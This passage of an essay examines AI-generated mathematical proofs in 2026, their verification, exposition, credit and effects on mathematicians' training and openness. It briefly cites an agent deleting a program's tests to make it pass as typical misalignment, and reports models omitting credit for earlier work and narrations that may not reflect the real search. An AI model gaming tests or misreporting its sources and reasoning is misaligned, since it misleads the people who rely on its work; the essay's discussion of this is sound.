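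Many experts also regarded the outside force as a loophole, because they usually thought about the problem without one. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge closed it by proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. They used AI heavily and took a different approach, in which a computer builds an approximate solution that repeats its shape on ever smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then turns it into an exact one.

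In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) describes the paper's strategy as broadly clear but says the paper still needs proper writing. He places it between two results that appeared at the same time: the pair's readable proof, with Matei Coiculescu, of blowup for the Euler equations without a force, and Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which consisted only of Lean code. AI contributed heavily to all three, and Alpöge worked on all three, so AI use alone cannot explain the large differences in how much a reader can learn from them.

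### Credit and hurried announcements

Mathematicians had complained about OpenAI's announcements before September. The company first presented its August results as solutions to problems that had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, objected that the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper he co-wrote. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he accused the company of running "roughshod" over earlier work. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, and his colleagues traced the key step in the non-sofic result to papers from 2016 and 2019.

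OpenAI corrected its announcement and promised small updates to the paper. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit, and blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible". The models can also fail to give credit. Wood, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, had found ideas in the literature that were very similar to an AI system's but that the system had not credited. She said a person who knew about those ideas and did not credit them would be guilty of malpractice.

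Missing citations deprive people of credit and make a proof harder to understand. A reader who knows that a step comes from a 2019 paper can look up what the step was originally for, and perhaps where the method fails. Without the reference, the step looks like an unexplained trick. OpenAI's policy is that nobody should claim human authorship of a proof that an AI system generated entirely. This policy covers the AI system's contribution but not its use of earlier papers.

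For the October release, OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study and set up procedures for revisions and citations. Within days it withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) are much harsher in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They call the release "industrial pollution" because it competes for a fixed supply of human attention. The two computer scientists had argued with Alan Perlis in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it, and they insist that posting a result is different from submitting it to that process.

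### Whether the solutions are only verdicts

The declaration warns about mass-produced verdicts of true or false. Counterexamples can fit this description because they can settle a conjecture without explaining much. djbinder looked for evidence that AI systems mostly settle conjectures this way and did not find it. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In the October release, they accounted for 78 of the 372 problems, also about a fifth.

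These figures show that AI can do much more than find counterexamples, but the form of an answer says little about how much it explains. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution is itself a kind of counterexample, and it describes a mechanism by which a smooth flow breaks down. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis establishes a sweeping general statement and, when it appeared, explained almost nothing to a human reader. (Fable's Jacobian counterexample is closer to what the medallists seem to have in mind.)

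Experts who read the proofs often found ideas in them. Roman Sauer, a mathematician who contributed to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He recognised it in the solutions to two October problems that "could not be farther apart", and called both "deeply creative". Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper behind the non-sofic result, called that result creative and elementary.

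Other experts were less impressed by the originality of the methods, even in one of the most remarkable October results. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where they might lie, not from any vertical strip within it. OpenAI's model proved that no zero has real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues quote a verdict of "nothing much" on the proof's originality, since the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But they also note that a later paper already builds on the result. A good deal of human mathematics also combines known methods, so that alone should not disqualify a proof.

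OpenAI also published a narration of the model's thinking with each of its ten August solutions. As Willison points out, the model reconstructed these narrations from reasoning traces that the company has not released, so outsiders cannot tell whether they describe the actual search. In October the company supplied summaries for only ten of the 372 problems. Whether a narration is faithful matters a great deal for understanding how the model works but less for learning the theorem, because a good lecturer also leaves out most of the false starts. Somebody learning the theorem needs an account that makes the idea seem natural, and a company could provide one for every result.

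People can come to understand proofs that AI systems find. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. The conjecture implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer a yes-or-no question with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reported the same month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

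The unit-distance result from May had a similar history. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, and by August OpenAI could list five further papers that followed from it. One of them showed that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers.

The medallists' claim about missing understanding therefore needs rewording, because AI systems produce more than verdicts. The declaration itself allows for this. According to 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a Chinese report on the text, the medallists accept that AI may produce correct and novel ideas, but say these cannot really come alive unless mathematicians develop them. An idea can now appear in a proof before anybody has learned it, and a company can announce the proof without waiting for anyone to learn it.

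Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that people could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in the October papers "if and when" the relevant mathematicians understood them. The unit-distance and Aaronson–Ambainis proofs each had the attention of experts who cared about that problem, so they are weak evidence that mathematicians can give the same attention to 372 problems at once.

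### What the companies say they want

One of several reasons OpenAI gives for its mathematical work is to measure its models, using open problems as a benchmark. In August it wrote that it continues to "evaluate our models on open research problems during development", and in September that its goal in releasing the Navier–Stokes proof was "to report on the substantial progress of our AI models". It also thought it important "to inform the world about the pace of AI progress".

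Its other aims are closer to those of mathematicians. It wants to give scientists "tools that accelerate discovery", and in August it was offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. In October it hoped its results would "push the frontier of human knowledge". The company also mentions understanding, mostly as work for other people to do afterwards. In August it invited mathematicians to place the results in context and "bring the ideas behind them to life". In October it promised better exposition in future and money for workshops and conferences on understanding major results from AI. This funding is real support, but it comes after the company has obtained its test result and made its announcement.

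OpenAI has expressed "deep respect and understanding for those concerned" and said that a technology company cannot answer the questions about disruption on its own. In September, surprised by its model's pace, it discussed how to inform mathematicians so as "to prepare and adapt the field". It has also written that safer AI systems may require "more deliberate choices about the pace of progress", but it did not commit in either statement to leaving any problem alone.

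Timothy Nguyen, speaking for himself rather than Google DeepMind, is more positive about the disruption. In Proofs and Prompts he writes that AI upsets a value system that rewards whoever first solves a difficult problem. If celebrated problems turn out to be easy for machines, he would count that as a discovery.

A company's published aims also serve as advertising. The Leiden Declaration, quoted by TNW, advises policymakers "Don't believe the hype" and warns that the industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do. The results of 2026 have largely settled doubts about capability, but the exaggeration in August was about how little people had achieved before AI was used.

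### Doğan's objection and the meaning of misalignment

Doğan finds it obvious that corporations have their own goals, and writes that "The companies have different goals from us" is "not a serious analysis". He is right that a difference in goals proves very little. Publishers and software companies also want to make money, and mathematicians have worked with them for generations. The difference does harm only where a company can achieve its goals in a way that sets mathematicians back.

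Several such places became visible in 2026. Once Lean accepts a proof, OpenAI knows what its model can do, so a readable version adds little to the test. OpenAI gains from being first, so a rumour can start a race. It also sells tools to the researchers it competes with. Buckmaster develops this last point in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (2026), where he says the companies collect unpublished work, private notes and grant applications, and calls the result an "egregious conflict of interest". An analysis like this would answer Doğan, but the medallists did not supply one. It would also show that a company can change some of its conduct without giving up its commercial aims, as OpenAI did when it began to publish the number of problems it had attempted.

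The divergence the medallists describe is between two groups of people, and a perfectly obedient model would not reduce it. In AI safety, a typical case of misalignment is an agent that deletes a program's tests when asked to make the program pass them. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes effort reports no such behaviour. Its researchers asked for a solution to a famous problem, and the agents found one. One of OpenAI's stated goals is to build AI that is "steerable, accountable, and connected to people", but a more steerable model would solve the problems the company chose even more reliably.

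The medallists' borrowed term, misalignment, describes the gap between solutions and understanding better than it describes the gap between OpenAI's goals and those of mathematicians. Goodhart's law also affects the rewards that developers use in training, but developers can change those rewards, whereas mathematicians never set OpenAI's goals. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics protested that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Many people mocked the sentence, including Aaronson, who imagined G. H. Hardy making the same objection to Srinivasa Ramanujan about his strange new identities. The sentence is a poor argument against publishing a theorem, but it is right that mathematicians had given OpenAI no task, so OpenAI did not fail them in the way a misaligned model fails the people who gave it one.

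## What happens between a proof and shared understanding

After Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians still have most of their work to do. In his August essay, Tao starts with the crude aim of solving as many open problems as possible and adds requirements until he has five successive stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having the community digest and accept it, and incorporating it into the definitive theory of the field. Mathematicians made only the first an explicit goal. The other four did much to turn solutions into understanding, so the damage the medallists fear would likely appear there.

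### From an open problem to a checked proof

Generation starts with an open problem and ends with a proposed proof. It used to take a mathematician or a small team months or years, and AI has sped it up more than any other stage. Most attempts still fail, including about nine in ten of those behind OpenAI's October release. A failed attempt can look just like a successful one until somebody checks it.

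Referees used to do nearly all the checking by reading. AI can now translate a proof into Lean, sometimes very quickly. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, with only occasional direction from people. AI can also look for mistakes in ordinary mathematical prose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OSVerify, a checking agent Liu helped to develop, found mistakes in eleven OpenAI preprints after OpenAI's own model had missed them.

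Verification has nevertheless fallen behind. According to Liu, about half of OpenAI's October manuscripts were unverified when they came out. Even after Lean checks a proof, a person who knows the subject has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

### From a checked proof to a textbook

Exposition turns a correct proof into a text that other specialists can follow. Authors normally do this themselves. AI tools write clean prose quickly, but Tao finds that they often fail to relate a result to earlier work or to give the overview that helps a reader decide whether the argument is worth reading. People seem to use AI much less for exposition than for checking proofs. Jiang and colleagues counted the entries on a community wiki about AI and Erdős's problems. By the end of June it listed formalisations for 184 problems and help with rewriting or exposition for nine. The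 wiki is selective, and contributors may not bother to record rewriting, so the real gap could be smaller.

Tao calls the traces of difficulty that polishing removes "natural friction", and illustrates their value with a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he annotated when he was young and very frustrated. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and in time he sought them out. A weaker student might have learned only to avoid them. But even a weaker student needs to know which few lines of a long proof need the most time, and these are hard to find when every line is written the same way. A model could mark the hard step, provided it can tell which step people will find hard.

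In the next stage, a readable text becomes, if all goes well, a result that other mathematicians trust and use. Editors and referees do much of this work without pay and with little credit. Tao thinks AI could help them by flagging submissions that lack proper checking, attribution or a coherent explanation, much as plagiarism software does now. He does not think it can replace them. His rule of thumb is that a result should stay unpublished unless its authors can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if a proof assistant has accepted it. By that standard, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still incomplete when it established the theorem in November.

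Weinreich doubts that people will want to check a flood of machine-written papers, which he thinks sounds boring. Editors already struggle to find a single referee even for great work. He expects AI companies to offer to automate refereeing too.

Canonicalization, the last stage, is how a result reaches students. Mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, replace the first proof with the right one, and connect it to neighbouring results, as Dedekind did when he turned Kummer's ideal numbers into ideals. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable, and the one AI can speed up least because it depends on broad agreement. Many applications become feasible only afterwards. The AI companies also depend on it, because their models learned mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries reworking.

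Some of this work can go quickly, as it did for the Komlós conjecture. In the early 1980s János Komlós asked whether vectors of length at most 1 can always be given plus and minus signs so that no coordinate of their sum exceeds a fixed constant, however many vectors and dimensions there are. In 2026 an AI system called Odin proved that they can, with a constant of about 7.5. The proof was technical and relied on advanced tools. Over the next thirty days, other groups lowered the constant to about 6.9, found an elementary proof, and wrote simplified accounts of two different approaches, as Hollom (2026) recounts in *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly*.

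Hollom presents a version of the elementary proof three times, first in outline, then with the motivation for each idea, and finally in full detail. Its constant is about 31, four times worse than Odin's. Hollom accepts the worse constant because the argument is easier to follow, which makes sense only if the goal is more than proving the theorem. AI helped people with some of the follow-up work of digesting the proof. They also had a head start, because specialists had worked on the problem for four decades and knew exactly where earlier methods had got stuck.

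### What First Proof found

The best controlled evidence on how well AI explains its proofs comes from First Proof, the testing project that Tao cites. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) took ten problems from the contributors' own research, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. They ran four AI systems themselves, gave them 24 hours and allowed no human help. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, at UCLA, and at Princeton built the other three, which were harnesses, or programs that call public models many times and combine the answers.

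The systems produced 39 solutions because one system returned no answer to one problem. Thirty experts graded the solutions as they would journal submissions, without knowing which system had written each one. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. Together, the systems produced solutions in the top two grades for seven problems, but no single system reached seven. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes the Zurich and Aarhus harness, reports that the harness reached six, at about $350 a problem, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reached four, at about $12 a problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* took the results as a sign that the models were useful but deeply flawed assistants.

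These grades are a poor measure of how well the solutions were explained, because the organisers told referees to give any comprehensible, correct solution at least "minor revisions", "however bad the exposition or citations". According to Abouzaid and colleagues, referees repeatedly complained that the systems handled routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". Referees found missing or faulty references in 23 of the 39 solutions. On a problem about Möbius bands contributed by Richard Schwartz, several solutions reused the terminology and even the labels of an earlier paper of his without citing it. None of the solutions to that problem included a figure, although specialists need figures to follow such constructions.

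UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found similar correct proofs for a problem in computability theory. The harness's proof was so pedantic that referees lost track of the argument, and it proved things no mathematician would have bothered to prove. They found ChatGPT's proof perhaps slightly better explained than a typical human solution. The UCLA team had built its harness on the same underlying model, which could write a clear proof, so the poor exposition may have come from the components the team added to make proofs rigorous.

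The organisers scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately for the third batch, which appeared on 14 October. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a solution needed at least 0.5 to pass. A wrong proof could therefore score lower than a blank answer. One of the five systems, Siege, declined to answer half the problems.

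ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven, and the other three systems passed four, three and none. But Jiang and colleagues report that ProofCouncil earned full marks for exposition on only four submissions, so at least five of its nine passing answers lost marks for exposition. Those answers may still have been readable. The problems and the scoring both changed between batches, so the results cannot show whether AI's explanations improved over the summer.

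Weinreich finds it absurd that AI companies help fund a neutral test of their own products, and notes that some of the companies' donations went to the referees as research grants. But anonymous grading is a reasonable protection against favouritism, and the referees' complaints suggest that they were not trying to promote the products.

### Proof abundance

Tao calls the coming period one of proof abundance, and its typical problem "proof indigestion". Proofs pile up wherever one stage handles them faster than the next. He points out that well before modern AI, the literature was growing, major proofs were getting longer and referees were under strain.

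Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems and their users produce 900 checked proofs a month, and mathematicians can digest 50. The backlog grows by 850 a month and reaches 10,200 after a year. Even if mathematicians tripled their capacity to 150, the backlog after a year would be 9,000. They would need eighteen times their original capacity to keep up. A faster prover or a faster version of Lean would only make the backlog grow more quickly.

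People have never digested every human paper either, and Weinreich concedes that many good ones have never been cited, so a backlog is not a loss in itself. If mathematicians pick the best 50 proofs out of 900, they may well learn more than when they had only 60 to choose from, but somebody has to find those 50 first.

If digesting a proof takes 100 hours of expert time and a first look takes two, then mathematicians have 5,000 hours a month for both. A first look at all 900 proofs takes 1,800 hours, leaving 3,200, enough to digest 32 proofs instead of 50. Selecting proofs this way is worthwhile only if the chosen ones are, on average, at least 56 per cent more valuable than those people would otherwise have read. A company can make this more likely with little effort by publishing an honest summary with every proof, which OpenAI did not do in October.

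First Proof gives a rough idea of how much expert time it takes to check a proof. Its thirty referees met at Harvard for two days to grade the second batch's 39 solutions, none longer than twelve pages, which comes to about one and a half expert-days per solution. At that rate, grading OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take some 1,100 expert-days and give mathematicians little more than a verdict on each.

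### The Jacobian counterexample

Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture went through the early stages almost at once. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using a polynomial for each new entry. A map is locally invertible if the output and a rough idea of the input are enough to recover the input exactly. It is invertible if the output alone is enough. The exponential function on the complex numbers is locally invertible but not invertible, since 0 and 2πi both give 1. According to the conjecture, every locally invertible polynomial map is invertible. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* traces a version of it to Ludwig Kraus in 1884 and its current form to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939.

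On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted the following map on X, with thanks to Fable for working during the World Cup final:

*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),
*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),
2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* ).

Checking the counterexample takes two short calculations. The Jacobian determinant, which combines the map's rates of change, equals −2 everywhere, so the map is locally invertible. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map as a whole is not invertible. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample in the proof assistant Isabelle by the next day.

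None of this shows how anyone could have thought of the map. Its degree is seven, so its determinant could have degree as high as 18. A polynomial of degree 18 in three variables has 1,330 coefficients, and all of them except the constant one must be zero. That puts 1,329 conditions on a map with only 360 coefficients, and Tao calls the example, in this form, a "massive miracle". (His blog compares 1,299 with 120, but 1,299 is a slip, and 120 counts the coefficients of only one of the map's three entries.)

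He published his explanation on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a day after the announcement. Other people had already found a geometric account, but he wanted one that used little algebraic geometry and as few miracles as possible. He begins by multiplying a linear expression, *L* = *as* + *bt*, by a quadratic one, *Q* = *cs*² + *dst* + *et*², which gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, any of which could have been *L*, so the same cubic comes from three different pairs and multiplication is not invertible.

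The map from *L* and *Q* to their product can still be locally invertible. If *L* and *Q* have no root in common, a small change to the cubic moves its roots only a little, so it remains clear which root belongs to *L*. Doubling *L* and halving *Q* also leaves the product unchanged, and Tao removes this ambiguity by requiring that *a*²*e* − *abd* + *cb*² = 1. The left-hand side, called the resultant, is zero exactly when *L* and *Q* share a root, so the equation also ensures that they don't.

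Multiplication now has the properties a counterexample needs, but the allowed pairs form a curved four-dimensional space, and the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Tao therefore keeps only the pairs whose product has an *s*²*t* coefficient of 1, so *ad* + *bc* = 1. These pairs form a three-dimensional space, which a change of coordinates turns into ordinary three-dimensional space. When *a* is not zero, the two equations determine *d* and *e* from *a*, *b* and *c*. When *a* is zero, they become *cb*² = 1 and *bc* = 1, so *b* and *c* must both be 1, while *d* and *e* are free. Some further algebra joins the two cases smoothly. In the new coordinates, multiplication is Fable's map, up to trivial changes of variable.

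A reader of this account can see why there are three colliding points and why the determinant is constant, and could try the same idea with other polynomials. There are essentially three ways to cut the four-dimensional space down to three dimensions, but only one works, and Tao admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this. His admission is a good example of natural friction, since readers learn from it where to look next. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen take a different route in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explaining which products of variables appear in the map but leaving its coefficients as an open problem.

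### Messengers

Weinreich illustrates his complaint about messengers with a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The novice is guaranteed either a win and a loss or two draws, but nobody would credit the novice with the win. Weinreich's example from mathematics is Tao's post, which he takes to be a report of AI-generated thoughts.

Tao says only, on What's new, that he used a chatbot to discuss various aspects of the problem and to confirm several of the calculations. We can't tell from this how much the chatbot contributed to the ideas. But the chess novice doesn't need to understand any of the moves, whereas Tao chose which tools to avoid, translated an argument from algebraic geometry into the language of analysis, and could identify the step he did not understand. He also describes the post as an exercise for himself. Regardless of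 who supplied the hints, the exercise worked if he understood the counterexample better by the end.

The comparison to a messenger fits some other people better. Weinreich reports that tens of sequel papers appeared within a week of the announcement, many written with a great deal of help from AI. An author who cannot answer questions about such a paper is a messenger, and would fail Tao's test of giving an expert talk.

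Liu ranks the people behind an AI-assisted proof by how much they add to human understanding. Those who understand the solution and help others understand it rank above those who solved the problem with AI tools, and far above those who built the tools. This is a personal opinion, but the Jacobian case supports it, since people learned little from the map itself beyond the fact that the conjecture was false.

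### If AI learns to explain

The poor exposition described so far is that of 2026 systems. In Proofs and Prompts, Doğan asks why anyone should assume AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but not at explaining them. Tao also expects AI's exposition to improve considerably, although he regards it as a fuzzier target than verification. ChatGPT's well-written solution in June suggests that they are right. AI might have an advantage over human authors. Thurston had to explain the same proof differently to topologists and analysts, whereas a model could write a version for each group and answer their questions at any time.

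Good machine explanations would take over some of the work of what the medallists call the human "transmission chain" that passes ideas on, but even a perfect explanation adds to nobody's understanding until someone reads it. In the invented example, if better explanations cut the time needed to digest a proof from 100 hours to 20, and choosing proofs took no time, mathematicians could digest 250 a month. That is five times as many as before, but they would still fall 7,800 behind in a year. For anyone who cares about understanding, the fivefold gain matters more than the backlog. The medallists' complaint would then be a strong argument for publishing the explanation along with the proof, but only a weak one against solving problems quickly.

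Readers would also need a way to tell whether an explanation is right. ProofCouncil's proof for the computability problem in First Proof's second batch was correct, but one referee called its overview of the strategy misleading at best and possibly just false. Lean would have accepted a formal version of the proof without checking the overview. The referee noticed the problem because they understood the argument. Other AI systems may come to catch such errors too, but people who have learned a subject only from machine explanations will find it harder to judge which system to trust.

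Canonicalization poses a different difficulty because it requires people to settle on the same definitions. If a model explains a theorem to each mathematician in the terms that person finds easiest, they may all understand it well and still have trouble using one another's lemmas. A model could suggest good common definitions, and mathematicians might be glad to adopt them, but they would still have to discuss, teach and agree on them. This work is a large part of the current transmission chain.

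Weinreich has a more basic reason to think that explanations will not be enough. He asks mathematicians whether they better understand the papers they read and referee or the ones they wrote. Most would probably choose their own papers, but they also spent far more time on those, so the comparison does not show that writing is irreplaceable. Students have always learned mathematics from textbooks that other people wrote, although they have also had to do the exercises.

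## What people learn from unsolved problems

The medallists call problem solving both a tool for understanding and a proxy for it. If they are right, people should learn something even from problems they fail to solve. A good example comes from Timothy Gowers's childhood.

### A boy's attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem

When Gowers was about 11, he heard of Fermat's Last Theorem and made a fairly serious attempt to prove it. He began with cubes, unaware that Leonhard Euler had settled that case more than 200 years earlier, and then narrowed the problem to neighbouring cubes. For these, the theorem implies that the difference between one cube and the next is never a cube. He worked out some of the differences, stared at them, and then took the differences of the differences.

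| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

The second differences rise in equal steps, so the third differences are all the same. Gowers tried other powers and found a general rule. Repeatedly taking differences of the *n*th powers eventually gives the constant *n*!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. For cubes this is 3! = 6, and for fourth powers it is 24.

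A little algebra, which he did not use at the time, explains the rule. The difference (*x* + 1)³ − *x*³ is 3*x*² + 3*x* + 1, its differences are 6*x* + 6, and their differences are 6. Each round lowers the highest exponent by one and multiplies that term's coefficient by the old exponent, so after *n* rounds the *n*th powers have become *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. The rule did not help with Fermat, because it does not show whether a cube appears further along the row of first differences. But when Gowers later studied difference sequences and polynomials at school, he understood them much better than he would have without those hours of play.

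Gowers warns that he has partly reconstructed the story from a few memories half a century old. He also went on to win a Fields Medal, and most children would probably learn less from trying the same thing. But to learn all this, he needed only a problem whose answer he had no quick way to find, not an open one. Ranade, who teaches electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, writes in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (2026) that her whole generation was lucky in this respect. She recalls that she and her friends had to challenge themselves because they could not quickly look things up.

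### Problems chosen to train a student

A doctoral student usually needs an unsolved problem that a beginner can manage. *Mathematicians need to act*, an essay by an early-career researcher in percolation theory, describes the usual choices. A supervisor asks the student to read a proof and extend it to a slightly more general case, or to apply a technique from one field in a slightly different setting. Students learn the techniques of their field by writing such proofs on their own.

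Tao, in *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, lists this training among the implicit goals of a research project. Two collaborators may say only that they want to prove a conjecture, but as they work they also learn where the main difficulties lie, which technique deals with each one and what questions come next, and they get better at solving problems. Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, explicitly names producing good mathematicians as one of the profession's two goals, alongside producing and understanding good mathematics. He also notes that almost every doctoral thesis has a main theorem.

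According to the percolation theorist's essay, AI is currently most capable on the problems that are useful for training doctoral students. A thesis problem gives a student both skill and a publishable result. Students can still acquire the skill by doing the work, but a result that a model can easily produce may no longer be publishable. A student who spends a year on such a problem may learn as much as students always did, but then apply for jobs without a publishable result. Supervisors could set harder problems, but many beginners might not be able to solve them. The essay mentions a more hopeful suggestion from Gowers, that the standard could become proving something with a model's help that the model cannot prove alone. This might be easier than the old standard, though it could also train people to direct a search more than to construct an argument.

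Teachers already see students learning less in ordinary courses. The same essay reports that many universities have noticed more students who hand in perfect homework but do extremely badly in in-person exams. Neither the essay nor Ranade compares students who used AI with similar students who did not, so their observations cannot show how much of the change AI caused. But the pattern is what one would expect when homework counts towards a grade and a model can do it.

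Research students will face a similar temptation if jobs go to whoever has the most theorems. But they have chosen their subject, and they work for years with a supervisor who is likely to notice if they can't explain their own lemmas. The essay also concedes that talented undergraduates can probably learn more with a language model than without one. The exam results are therefore good evidence that students skip work they can avoid, but much weaker evidence about what researchers learn from using AI on problems they care about.

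Motivation may matter more for research training than cheating does. The day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, a student came to Ranade's office hours and asked to talk about the result as a kind of therapy. Another told her that models can now do everything from a prompt, and "I don't feel like putting in any effort at all". Many undergraduates in her laboratory who would once have applied for doctoral programmes now prefer to go straight into industry. She compares mathematics to basketball, which needs a generation of enthusiastic players to find one Steph Curry. Even a society that wanted only great mathematicians would have to train tens of thousands of people to find them.

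### The supply of good problems

Experienced researchers need suitable problems too. On 8 September, the day OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tao (2026) repeated on Mastodon his warning that AI is mining the good ones in a non-renewable way. He argued that they can run short even though there are infinitely many questions to ask, just as a country surrounded by ocean can run short of drinking water. Most possible questions, such as which digit of π is in position 10 to the power 10¹⁰, show no sign of connecting to anything else, and there is no reason to think their answers would teach anyone anything. Others are so easy, or so far beyond known techniques, that people would learn nothing from trying them.

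A fruitful problem therefore has to fall within a fairly narrow range of difficulty, and AI makes that range harder to locate. Mathematicians used to look for promising questions just beyond the reach of their methods. Tao writes that in many fields, AI tools have now flattened the landscape of difficulty that guided them. Some problems are certainly still too hard for AI, because difficulty has no upper limit and some questions are undecidable, but nobody can say where the hard ones begin. He attributes this partly to the speed of change and partly to the companies' refusal to disclose their failures. OpenAI later disclosed how many problems it had tried for its October release. That total helps in judging the model, but a student can't use it to predict which problem will still be open in two years.

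The October release shows how suddenly one person's supply of unsolved problems can disappear. Calegari quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who found that it included claimed proofs of every major open problem he had publicly mentioned in his career, in talks, lectures, articles and grant proposals. Duminil-Copin had expected to see a few of them on the list, but "not all at once" and "not with such nonchalance."

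Tao has suggested labelling some problems as requiring analysis. The label could show students and editors that an answer alone does not finish the problem. Companies could still announce answers, but people would have something left to work on and a reason to do it.

### Why mathematicians may stop sharing ideas

Tao thinks that identified, promising problems are now the scarce resource. If a rumour can start a race to solve one, as happened with Navier–Stokes, mathematicians have good reason to keep quiet, and he fears that this secrecy would reverse centuries of open science.

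Mathematicians used to be able to share ideas safely because carrying them out took so much work. In *Mathematicians need to act*, a percolation theorist describes a plan for a proof that combines a technique from one paper with an observation from the classical theory. Someone else who heard the plan would need three to six months and about 70 pages to complete the proof, and colleagues would consider it in poor taste to do so. The theorist estimates that a leading model might complete it for about $200 in tokens. Disapproval restrains people who want to keep their colleagues' respect, but it has much less effect on a stranger who subscribes to such a model.

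Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, also suspects that the effort needed to turn even a full outline into a proof has helped to keep mathematics open. Two weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he reported that colleagues had told him they would no longer post on the preprint server arXiv. He had seen trainees rush papers online for fear that others would quickly carry out strategies they had outlined in earlier work. He had also begun advising his own students to be extra careful about sharing work in progress. These are one mathematician's observations over a few weeks, but his account of his own advice is first-hand evidence.

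Secrecy would protect a researcher's current project but harm other people's future ones. Auffinger writes that many discoveries began with conversations at coffee breaks, in hallways or on hiking trails, where somebody else saw an obstacle or a better direction. Secrecy would probably hurt young mathematicians most, because they have few ideas of their own to guard and get many of their problems from other people's talks. They also have the strongest reason to be careful about what they share. Buckmaster thinks senior colleagues have a responsibility to protect the ideas of graduate students and postdocs.

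Auffinger looks to biology for a precedent. During the Human Genome Project, the Bermuda Principles called for researchers to release sequence data rapidly. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to combine this openness with proper recognition for data producers, and it gave responsibilities to producers, users and funding agencies. Auffinger does not know what the equivalent for mathematics would be. Funders could pressure university researchers, but an AI company that pays for its own computing does not need grants.

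### Thurston and the emptying of foliations

Long before AI could prove theorems, people abandoned a field of mathematics after a burst of rapid solutions. In the early 1970s William Thurston worked on foliations, which fill a space with layers that fit together smoothly, as parallel lines fill a plane. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, 2019) quotes his description of a foliation as a space "made out of a striped fabric". Such stripes can cover the surface of a doughnut, but on a sphere they have to break down somewhere. In 1976 Thurston published a theorem that a closed space of any dimension has a smooth foliation, with layers one dimension lower than the space itself, exactly when a number called its Euler characteristic is zero. This number is 0 for a doughnut's surface and 2 for a sphere. Before this theorem, mathematicians had only particular examples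 in higher dimensions.

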